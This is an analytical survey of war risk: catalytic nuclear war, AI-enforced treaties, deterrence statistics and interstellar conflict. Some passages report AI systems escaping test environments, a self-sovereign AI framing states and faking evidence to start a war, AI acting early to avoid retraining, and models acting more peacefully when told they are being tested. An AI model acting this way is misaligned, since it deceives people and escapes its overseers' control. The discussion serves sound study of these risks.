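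Getting the materials for a weapon, or producing and delivering it, is often harder than learning how to make it. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude nuclear weapon would be simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. Almost nobody can get plutonium, and an AI system that explained the design would not change that. Fearon likewise suspects that terrorists have struggled more to produce and deliver chemical and biological agents in quantity than to learn how to make them. In the example above, if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the yearly risk with a million capable people would fall from 63 to 1 per cent. However, a disease that spreads by itself is much easier to deliver. According to a review that Fearon cites, experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

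Defences may also improve. Bostrom and Nielsen both favour speeding up protective technologies, such as early outbreak detection, relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and suggests taxing technologies that harm others. This approach mainly delays the danger, and Bostrom accepts that it would not be enough if destruction stayed easier than protection even once technology had matured.

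Another objection is that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. If a surveillance state stopped 90 per cent of attempts but made ten times as many people want to try, it would be no safer. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family, so there is little reason to think the effect is nearly that large. He would prefer to identify in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, and avoid them. That would be useful where it is possible, although a detailed map of dangerous technologies would also interest people who want to use them.

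### Catalytic war

Small groups could also do enormous harm without weapons of mass destruction of their own, by provoking countries that have them. In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately draws two nuclear powers into conflict, or worsens a crisis between them. During the Cold War, the main fear about catalytic war was that a small nuclear power would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other, but this never happened.

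Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that AI makes catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a war between nuclear powers, more plausible. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and nothing more came of it. The case shows only that a crude fake can provoke a public threat from a senior minister. Getting a state to move missiles would presumably take false evidence in secret channels as well as in the news.

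Johnson expects AI to help third parties cause wars. A third party might interfere with the satellites and radars that warn of an attack. This is probably too difficult for unsophisticated groups today, but AI could make it possible for more of them. A third party could also use AI to flood officials with false information during a crisis, when overloaded people tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements.

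Governments can partly protect themselves by remembering that a third party may be behind an attack. Suppose a country's early-warning network comes under cyberattack during a crisis. If its rival would do this in one crisis in 100, and third parties in ten in 100, the chance that the rival is responsible is only about 9 per cent. A government that knows this has good reason to wait. But the rival knows it too, and could attack hoping that someone else would be blamed.

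A third party also needs a motive. Few groups would benefit from a full nuclear war, since it could ruin them too. More would benefit from a crisis, for example one that brought a powerful ally to their aid. The more likely danger is therefore that a third party starts a crisis on purpose and cannot control what follows.

### An AI system as the third party

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) proposes that the third party might not be human. He wrote the paper after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments. He is concerned with what he calls self-sovereign AI, meaning systems that earn enough money to pay for their own computing power and need no human help to keep running. Such a system would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on one company's data centre. Panda thinks the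 first plausible example is probably getting closer.

An AI system could cause a nuclear war without having war as its goal or having access to nuclear weapons. In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear powers start to regulate the computers the system runs on, so it launches a cyberattack on one and frames the other. In another, it spends years posing online as an independent analyst of a country's missiles. Its analysis is always right, and the rival's intelligence agency comes to trust it. Then, in a crisis, it publishes invented evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. It could also pay a militia to start shooting on a disputed border.

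Most of these schemes need an AI that plans over long periods and judges human reactions well. A system that good at planning should also see that a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and chip factories it depends on, though it might still miscalculate, as governments do. The most believable of Panda's scenarios requires much less of the AI, which only has to be in a country's networks during a crisis. The country finds it, cannot tell who controls it, and assumes that its enemy does.

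### Could humans and AI systems go to war?

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, treats AI systems as one of the warring sides. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. They would not need their own state to fight a war. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems could fight as rebels inside existing countries. He uses Fearon's bargaining model to ask whether such systems and humanity would reach a settlement.

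Suppose people and AI systems each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Each side then expects to get 0.4 of the total by fighting, which leaves room for a settlement. But Goldstein expects many people to assume that machines will always be obedient servants, and so to be certain of victory. People would then expect 0.8 from a war while the AI systems still expected 0.4, so no settlement could give both sides as much as they expected from fighting.

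Nobody can convert a score on a test of AI ability into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence in different ways. These are better reasons than human vanity to expect them to disagree about who would win.

Humans and AI systems would also have trouble trusting each other's promises. AI systems keep improving, so humanity would be the declining side and would have the usual motive to fight early. The most obvious concessions would make this worse, because the side that made them would end up at the other's mercy. AI systems would be in that position once they accepted an off switch, and people would be in it soon after they let AI systems improve themselves.

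Goldstein's most original argument is that humans and AI systems may struggle to keep a war between them limited. Suppose each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then the better choice only for a side that thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by relying on obvious limits that applied to both sides, such as a border or a ban on gas. During the Korean War, for example, China and the United States kept their fighting to the peninsula. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for them sparing ours, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

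The model fits this case only in part. It requires two sides that can each make a decision and keep to it. Humanity has never acted as a single side, and AI systems built by rival companies for rival governments may have no more in common with one another than with their owners. Some could well fight alongside people. Which side is declining is also less clear than Goldstein suggests. An AI system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it may have little time left to act, even as AI in general grows stronger, which would give it a reason to act early.

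The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists methods of inspecting an AI system to verify its commitments among possible tools. These would address only half of Goldstein's worry about promises. People could check the AI system's promises, but the system would still have to trust people to keep theirs, and people can change their minds or their laws.

Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, trade, and political rights for AI systems. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that they and humans would have a border to respect. Some of these proposals conflict. Land and property would give AI systems something to lose, but would also make them stronger and better able to act together, which he elsewhere wants to prevent.

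It is uncertain how soon any of this could matter. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that in the near term AI is unlikely to take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, and believes people can avoid this. Goldstein's argument also applies only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, because a far stronger side would not bargain with a far weaker one. If AI improved very quickly, that period could be short. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control might become the dominant power, and people would then have little to bargain with.

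## Lasting rivalry, a single dominant power or an enforced treaty

Rivals who avoid war this year, whether states or AI systems, must avoid it again every year after. Rendall and colleagues consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If they are right, then to last, a civilisation must either keep reducing the risk or replace rivalry with something else, such as a single dominant power or a treaty that AI enforces.

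### Whether deterrence must fail eventually

In *Nuclear War*, Hellman compared deterrence to Russian roulette with a many-chambered revolver. He counted every small war and every computer fault as another pull of the trigger. Adding chambers lowers the risk of each pull, which postpones the fatal shot but doesn't prevent it. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

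If the risk of a catastrophic war starts at 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one depends almost entirely on how that risk changes later.

| Yearly risk after the start | No such war in 100 years | None in 1,000 years | None ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Halves once, after 50 years | 69% | 7% | 0% |
| Falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on | 76% | 47% | 0% |
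| Halves every 50 years | 76% | 70% | 70% |

A single reform only delays war, and so does a risk that falls too slowly, as in the third row. Peace can last for ever only if the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is limited. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes an optimistic example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and governments cut it by a fifth every year, the total for all time is only 5 per cent. But they would have to bring the yearly risk down to about one in 9,000 within 20 years, and keep cutting it after that.

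The same article objects that the risk of war in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban crisis had frightened people in 1962. This is true, but a war is still bound to come eventually if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed minimum above zero, however small and whatever has happened before. Learning from a crisis helps in the long run only if people keep learning and do not forget.

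In *Reflections*, Scouras considers the assumption that the risk will never decline improbable over long periods, because the world changes too much. This is a fair reason to reject certainty about failure but a weaker reason to expect success, since change could also increase the risk.

### What the record of wars can show

If great wars have long been growing rarer, there is some reason to hope that the trend will continue. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they have. In *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (2013), he points out that no great powers have fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Deaths in war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people worldwide during the Second World War to less than one in this century. He partly credits human inventions such as trade, democracy and international organisations, which people can keep improving.

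The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term decline over the last 200 years in how often wars start or how deadly they become. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, leaving aside the world wars, the typical rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He was more worried about how wars grow. If wars continue at 50 a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one will kill over 1 per cent of the world's population in battle within 100 years, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019).

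Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the peace since 1945 could be due to chance. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and he counted the deadliest quarter as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated many alternative histories by keeping the dates of the wars and drawing their sizes at random from the same record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the post-war one. If large wars continued at the post-war rate, the peace would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 to become statistically unusual.

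This test is hard to pass because it allows the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in the record. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations were among the good reasons to single out the years after the Second World War. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance of five or fewer coming after 1939 would have been only about one in ten. That is weak evidence of a real decline. Clauset says that his results rule out only a dramatic change.

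Very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Those that killed more than 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, any 60-year period has a slightly better than even chance of passing without one. Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that the true average death toll of major conflicts is roughly twice the recorded average, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

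In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to Taleb, Pinker accepts that the worst imaginable war may now be more destructive, but argues that war may still have become less likely. Besides counts of wars, he notes that rich countries have reduced conscription and no longer make plans to attack one another, which would be odd if France and Germany were as likely to fight as they were in 1910.

Other statistical work gives Pinker some support. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that found possible turning points around 1950 and 1965. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reports that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, which does not fit a constant risk of conflict. Under a power law, very long gaps are more common and the risk falls the longer peace has lasted. A pair of states at peace for 80 years would be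 about half as likely to fight in the next year as a pair at peace for 40. This resembles the third row of the table, where the risk keeps falling, but too slowly to prevent war forever.

Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, observed that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and that the world had not gone 17 years without one since before Napoleon. That period of peace ended in 2022, when Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine.

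### Why new technology limits these data

Clauset found a steady pattern of war across nearly two centuries, despite the arrival of railways, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and he calls this a mystery. The pattern is only weak evidence that technology hardly matters, because with just 24 large wars to study, a technology could have doubled or halved the risk without the data clearly showing it.

The data also come from a world in which no war could kill everybody. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no conflict in their record killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population, and a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia. They warn that people now have the technology to wipe out humanity. Records of past wars cannot show how often a war that wiped out humanity would occur.

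Advanced AI could also remove whatever has kept the peace. Great powers may have avoided war since 1945 because they feared retaliation or because they traded with each other. AI could make retaliation less certain, and automation could reduce trade. The past 80 years would then be a poor guide to the future risk of war, and past wars are better evidence of how large the danger has been than of how it will change.

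### Rivalry that continues indefinitely

In the most hopeful version of lasting rivalry, there are few rivals, defence takes few resources, retaliatory forces are safe from attack, and the risk of war falls as technology matures and leaders gain experience. Nobody has to conquer the world or trust a new authority, and rivalry offers some protection against bad government. Bostrom (2005) notes in *What is a Singleton?* that when one state stagnates, others may overtake it, its people can leave, and more successful countries give its reformers a model to follow.

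Even a rivalry that never led to war could do lasting harm. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that military and economic competition acts on societies somewhat as natural selection acts on animals. A society can choose how to live, but if its choices leave it weak, stronger societies will eventually conquer it or force it to change. For example, Japan's shoguns kept their country largely closed and neglected firearms for more than two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan soon had a new government, a conscript army and Western-style factories.

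A small difference in growth rates produces a large difference in economic size if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two societies start with equal economies, but one gives up some growth for leisure and nature, and grows by 2 per cent a year while its rival grows by 3 per cent. Its economy is 38 per cent as large as its rival's after a century, and less than 1 per cent as large after five centuries.

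In the past, military rivalry sometimes favoured humane societies, because states needed healthy soldiers and educated workers. If machines did the fighting and the work, a government would gain little strength by treating its people well. Rendall and colleagues report a similar worry about AI, that states that do not prioritise power will lose influence to those that do. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think competitive pressures will always push in a good direction.

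The pressure that rivalry puts on societies to give up everything except power depends on how hard conquest is. If every society could deter invasion as cheaply as North Korea does, a slower-growing society could stay as it was, at least until a rival found a way around its defences. The conditions that make rivalry peaceful therefore also weaken this pressure.

### A singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most decisions to the communities within it. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

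A singleton is attractive because it could end arms races and wars between states altogether, instead of only making them less likely. It could also protect societies that did not want to compete. On a smaller scale, Braumoeller found that international orders, such as the Western liberal one, mostly keep the peace among their own members but make war with other orders more likely, a risk that a singleton would avoid because there would be no other order.

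Trying to create a single dominant power could be as dangerous as the rivalry it was meant to end, because other states may go to war to prevent it. Suppose the attempt had a 35 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic war, and success removed the danger for good. If continued rivalry carried a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the attempt would be safer over any period longer than 86 years. If the risk from rivalry halved every 50 years, the attempt would never be safer, because rivalry would have only a 30 per cent chance of ever leading to such a war. An ambitious government could easily persuade itself that rivalry was bound to fail, and uncertainty about past trends would make that belief hard to disprove.

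A singleton might also become a tyranny. Bostrom describes it as putting all the eggs in one basket, since people would have nowhere to flee to and no better-run country to copy. The danger extends to countries that are not already dictatorships. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators in the United States.

A world government might not end war either, because its subjects could rebel. According to Clauset, civil wars were about three times as common as wars between states from 1823 to 2003, but tended to be smaller. A government always at risk of a serious revolt would not meet Bostrom's definition. Until now no ruler could have met it for long, because rulers age and depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey.

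Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could allow an institution to keep the same goals for millions of years or longer. People forget, die and reinterpret what their predecessors wanted, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself, compare them and restore any that have changed. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution repairs its copies every year by majority vote. With three copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With nine, this would happen about once in 80 million years.

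The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original design would be in all of them, and the institution would preserve it. This is the most serious objection to a singleton, because the same methods would protect a terrible government as well as a good one, and nobody outside could correct the terrible one.

### A treaty that AI enforces

AI could instead preserve a treaty among states that otherwise remained independent. The states might jointly build a system to monitor factories and data centres, and program it to interpret the treaty as the founders did. Such a treaty could be much narrower in scope than a singleton, limiting weapons but leaving taxes, laws and ways of life to each country.

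Inspection would not have to be perfect to deter cheating on an arms treaty. Suppose two states each get 2 units of benefit a year if both keep to a limit on arms and 1 if neither does. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 3, and the other gets nothing. Once inspectors catch a state cheating, the treaty collapses for good and each state gets 1 a year. If each state values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, neither gains by cheating as long as inspectors have at least a one-in-nine chance of catching it each year.

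Enforcing a treaty is harder if a cheat can win outright. If one undetected year of cheating were enough to secure the payoff of 3 for ever, inspectors would need at least a 56 per cent chance of catching the cheat in that year. A treaty is therefore harder to enforce during the transition, when governments need it most, than in the settled long run, when no secret project is likely to transform the balance of power.

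Rendall and colleagues think a key question is whether states would accept the monitoring that a treaty on superintelligence would require. Game theorists have studied an extreme form of monitoring, in which each side can read the program that will make the other side's decisions.

### When programs can read each other

If the same two states choose only once, neither can punish the other later, and cheating seems unavoidable. Whatever the other does, a state that builds weapons gains 1 and its rival loses 2. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

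Suppose each state hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Researchers have known since the 1980s that this can make cooperation stable, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). The simplest program complies if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise arms. If both states use it, both get 2. A state that switches to any other program makes its rival arm, and then gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching, so theorists call the pair of programs a program equilibrium.

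This arrangement is very fragile. If an engineer adds a harmless comment to one copy of the code, the programs no longer match and both states arm. Two rival governments would also be very unlikely to write identical software.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents programs that can cooperate without being identical. One of them, FairBot, complies only if it can prove that the other program will comply with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the deadlock. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument:

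1. Let P be the statement that FairBot complies when it meets FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and comply, so P will be true. The logical system that FairBot uses can itself prove this conditional statement.
3. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and comply, and each state gets 2.

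A state cannot exploit FairBot by sending a program that arms. A sound proof system cannot prove that this program will comply, because it won't, so FairBot arms too and the cheating state gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that different proof-based programs of this kind also cooperate with one another, so rivals would not have to agree on a single design.

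Nobody can work out how today's AI systems will behave from their code, so proofs about their behaviour aren't currently possible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses an alternative for programs that are hard to interpret. In, say, 5 per cent of cases, the program complies unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does there. The unconditional choices stop the two programs from simulating each other for ever. A state that always arms against this program gets 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it would get by complying.

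The simplest version breaks down with three players because each simulation then has to simulate two others. Each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so there are over 600 at the tenth level. The United States, Russia and China would face this problem. A real AI system might also notice that it was in a simulation and comply only there. Language models in Chupilkin's experiment already gave more peaceful answers when told that someone was testing them.

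Inspection can also make an unfair agreement stable. Suppose A's program arms 40 per cent of the time if B always complies, and every time if B refuses. B gets 1.2 on average by complying and 1 by refusing, so it complies, and A gets 2.4 on average. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might help states make binding commitments, which could serve coercion as well as cooperation. A powerful state might use such commitments to make its advantage permanent.

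The greatest difficulty in verifying a treaty by reading a rival's military software is that the code may control only the forces the rival has declared. Reading it would not reveal a hidden factory or a second army under human command. Each side would still need ordinary inspectors, sensors and spies to confirm that the program it had read was really in charge. AI could improve all of these, but a government would have to open its most secret sites to inspection.

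Someone must also act when inspectors find a violation. If the treaty's AI system commands forces strong enough to disarm a great power, it could probably rule that power too, and the treaty has created something close to a singleton. If the system can only report violations, the members must punish them, and peace still depends on deterrence. The second design seems wiser while nobody knows how to build an enforcer that everyone could trust for centuries. It would leave some risk of war each year, but earlier warning of cheating could help keep that risk falling. It would also let members correct a mistake in the treaty, which they might be unable to do if an enforcer followed the original terms perfectly.

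## Rivalry across space at the limits of technology

A message from our galaxy would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and the reply would take just as long. If people or AI systems ever settled both galaxies, the two populations could hardly negotiate, correct mistakes in a treaty, inspect each other's weapons or obey a common government. Whether they fought would depend largely on how effective attacks were over such a distance.

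War across space may be easier to predict than the next war on Earth, where a new weapon can always upset the balance, because mature technology is limited only by physics. Nothing travels faster than light, beams of light spread out, and moving mass takes energy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues from these limits that war between galaxies would strongly favour the defender. Rob Wiblin presented the argument for 80,000 Hours in 2026.

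### Three weapons for a war between galaxies

Millidge imagines two civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. One could attack the other with lasers, very fast projectiles or an invasion fleet.

A laser attack would come without warning, because no signal can arrive before the laser's light. By combining beams from many stars, an attacker might deliver 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. By Wiblin's figures, this would blow Earth apart in about a millisecond, since the energy needed is about 10^32 joules, although he says it would take a few microseconds. Either would be too fast for anyone on Earth to notice.

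The laser is hard to aim at anything that can change course, because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Planets and stars move predictably enough to hit. But if a space habitat changed its speed by 100 metres a second, about as fast as a high-speed train, just after the attacker's last view of it, it could be anywhere in a region more than 3 light years across by the time the beam arrived. A 10^35-watt beam spread over that whole region would be only a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

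Projectiles can steer towards a moving target as they approach, but they are slower than light. One travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would take about 2.78 million years to arrive, so a defender that saw the launch would have up to 280,000 years' warning (Wiblin says 250,000). At 99 per cent of light speed, the warning would shrink to about 25,000 years. The defender can use lasers to blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, without having to destroy it. The projectile will then probably never hit anything.

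An invasion fleet has to slow down before it arrives. If it used rockets, it would have to carry the fuel for braking all the way and point its exhaust at the enemy for thousands of years. It would then face a defender whose industry is all close at hand.

Millidge's ideal defender takes hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats that change course at random. It also builds sensors far outside its galaxy, keeps hidden weapons for retaliation, and hunts down any self-copying machines that get in. Living this way is less efficient than settling around stars, but attacking such a defender would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Millidge concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could gain, so only one that wanted destruction for its own sake would have much reason to fight.

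At this distance, retaliation would arrive 5 million years after the attacker fired, too late to deter a government that valued each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's. But such a government would also have no reason to attack for gain, since its settlers would need at least 2.5 million years to reach the conquered galaxy.

### Which physical objections matter

The anonymous critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises nine objections to Millidge's essay, though it accepts that the conclusion is probably right. The main objection is that a laser beam spreads out with distance. The spot's width is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the laser. To focus on an Earth-sized planet as far away as Andromeda, a near-infrared laser would have to be about 2 million kilometres wide, six times the distance to the Moon. According to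 the critique, Millidge assumed a width of about 1,000 kilometres.

The critique overcorrects, however, by requiring a laser at least 100 billion kilometres wide. By its own formula, a laser that wide would light up a spot no more than about 600 metres across. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it dismisses lasers at this range, because the spots it calculates are about a thousand times too wide.

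Even Millidge's smaller lasers would be deadly to a planet. Fired from Andromeda, each would light up a spot about 29 million kilometres wide, so Earth would receive only about a five-millionth of the energy. With a 10^35-watt laser, that would still be enough to destroy Earth in about an hour and a half.

The critique's other main objections differ in how much they matter.

| Objection | Effect on Millidge's conclusion |
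|---|---|
| Lasers spread across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle | Small, because an attacker can schedule shots at planets and stars long in advance |
| Gravity focuses light behind a black hole, so hiding there is no protection | Small, because the defender loses only one kind of shelter |
| Scattered habitats give off as much heat as crowded ones | Moderate, because projectiles could find them by their heat |
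| A fleet can brake with a magnetic sail instead of fuel | Small, because invasion becomes cheaper but the sail still gives off visible radiation |
| Deflecting a projectile takes far more than a nudge | Small, because launching it takes about a million times more energy |
| Real rivals are unlikely to be equal | Large |

In the critique's example, a projectile of a billion kilograms is one light hour away and travelling at 90 per cent of light speed. Pushing it 100 kilometres off course would take about 10^20 joules, far less than the roughly 10^26 joules it carries. Timing is a more serious problem, because observers at the target would not see the projectile pass the one-light-hour mark until it was less than seven minutes away. The defender would therefore need sensors and lasers much further out.

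*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers self-copying probes the strongest weapon, because a single one that slipped through could multiply. In one design it describes, each probe makes ten copies in 5,000 years, so one probe has about 1,000 descendants after 15,000 years. A defender that already occupied the galaxy would have a long time to find them, though less if the probes copied themselves faster. Copying errors would also be a risk for the attacker. If each copy had a 99.9 per cent chance of being exact, only 37 per cent would match the original after 1,000 generations, and some of the rest might no longer attack anyone.

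Inequality matters most because Millidge assumes that the defender is as advanced as its attacker and ready for war. The defender's million-to-one advantage in energy could make up for being much poorer than the attacker, but not for being unprepared. Humanity is about as unprepared as a civilisation can be, since nearly everyone lives on Earth. Wiblin takes some comfort from the fact that nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years, which suggests that no hostile galactic civilisation is nearby.

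A young civilisation could also alarm an older one by growing quickly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes travellers approaching Earth so close to the speed of light that they would see 10,000 years of human history in less than a year. From their point of view, a harmless neighbour could become a threat very quickly, giving them a reason to hide or to strike first. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) is more reassuring, arguing that a civilisation with no need to fear retaliation has little need to destroy others. But it also accepts that no defence is certain and that nobody could verify a promise from so far away, so a fast-growing neighbour could still provoke a preventive war.

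### Shorter distances

Most of the defender's advantages shrink as the attacker gets closer.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Width of a laser that can focus on a planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby star (4 light years) | 8 years | 5 months | 4 km |
| Across our galaxy (100,000 light years) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 90,000 km |
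| Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 2 million km |

The habitat that changed its speed by 100 metres a second would be much more vulnerable 4 light years from its enemy. In the eight years light takes to travel there and back, it could move only about 25 million kilometres from its expected position. If the enemy spread the output of one Sun-like star over the whole region where the habitat might be, the light there would be about 140 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. To be safe, the habitat would have to move much faster or change course much more often.

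Millidge accepts that attack and defence would be more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or within a shared galaxy, than between galaxies, though he still gives defence a small advantage. That advantage is also much less certain, and rivals from Earth would meet at these shorter distances first.

### Attack and defence in Earth orbit

In Earth orbit, many military writers think attack has the advantage. In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), the US Space Force officer Brian Goodman argues that satellites cost far more than the means of disabling them. A new GPS satellite costs about $497 million, but in one experiment a $420 radio jammed a drone's GPS at close range. In 2008 the United States spent $40–60 million shooting down one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions. Goodman adds that cheaper launches make it easier to put weapons into orbit, while better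 tracking makes satellites harder to hide.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) agrees that defenders in orbit lack the fortifications, cover and nearby supplies that help them on the ground. It argues that this gives states more reason to strike first, but that deterrence and arms control can still prevent war.

The offence-defence balance depends on what it costs to keep a satellite service running, whereas Goodman compares the price of a satellite with the price of hitting it. A $50 million missile is worth firing at a $500 million satellite, but not at a $1 million satellite in a network of thousands. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that such networks are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable much of a network at once, as The Space Force Journal warns, but it would also damage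 the world economy.

Attack therefore probably has the advantage when the targets are a few expensive satellites, and defence has it when they are many cheap ones, unless the attacker has nuclear weapons and little in orbit to lose. Armed forces' beliefs about this balance matter too. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, points out that such beliefs shape military doctrine, which determines what the forces buy, and that their purchases then reinforce the beliefs.

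### Deudney's case against settling the solar system

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling the solar system would make war more dangerous. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes his conclusion that colonisation "is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided". In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney described a "solar archipelago" in which Earth would be at a disadvantage and settlers would become separate species, perhaps very rapidly with genetic engineering. According to Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), the book argues that Earth's strong gravity makes it easy to attack from space and hard to defend, and that fear of attack could push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. Deudney would put off settlement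 for at least a few centuries.

Deudney is especially worried about asteroids. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, he points out that the technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth is essentially the same as the technology for aiming one at it. Two astronomers proposed an asteroid weapon in 1964, and calculated that an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide would strike with the energy of several million megatons of explosive. Deudney wants to allow only a consortium of leading states to move asteroids.

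*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues that it is much easier to make an asteroid miss Earth than to make it hit. Changing an asteroid's speed by about 2 centimetres a second ten years before impact is enough to move it by roughly Earth's radius. An attacker would have to aim at least that accurately, and a defender could undo years of the attacker's work with one small push. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* adds that an attacker might have to wait centuries for a large asteroid to pass near a particular target, and that nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim. It also argues that space settlements could survive a war that destroyed civilisation on Earth and help rebuild it.

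Asteroids are the weakest part of Deudney's case. His worry about rivalry is stronger, because settlement would create more independent powers that might have little in common. Fenwick notes that Deudney's book pays little attention to AI. If machines can build factories and habitats without human labour, new powers could arise well before Deudney's few centuries are over. These powers could also develop dangerous AI where Earth's governments could not easily stop them. But distance alone would not prevent Earth and Mars from sharing a government, since a message takes at most 22 minutes to travel between them, much less time than news took to cross the United States in 1787.

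### The race to claim territory

If nobody can conquer a settled galaxy, whoever settles it first will probably keep it. Wiblin calls the settlement phase "a form of cosmic land grab" and expects it to decide almost permanently who owns what. Strong defence therefore reduces the incentive to attack territory others hold, but increases the incentive to reach unclaimed territory first. Suppose a territory is worth 100 units of resources and conquering it would use up 150. Nobody would attack its owner, but while it was still empty, two equal rivals might each use almost 50 units trying to get there first, together wasting nearly all the territory's value.

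Millidge's follow-up, *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), cites earlier work suggesting that self-copying probes could settle other galaxies using little energy. It warns that new discoveries in physics or cosmology could change its conclusions dramatically.

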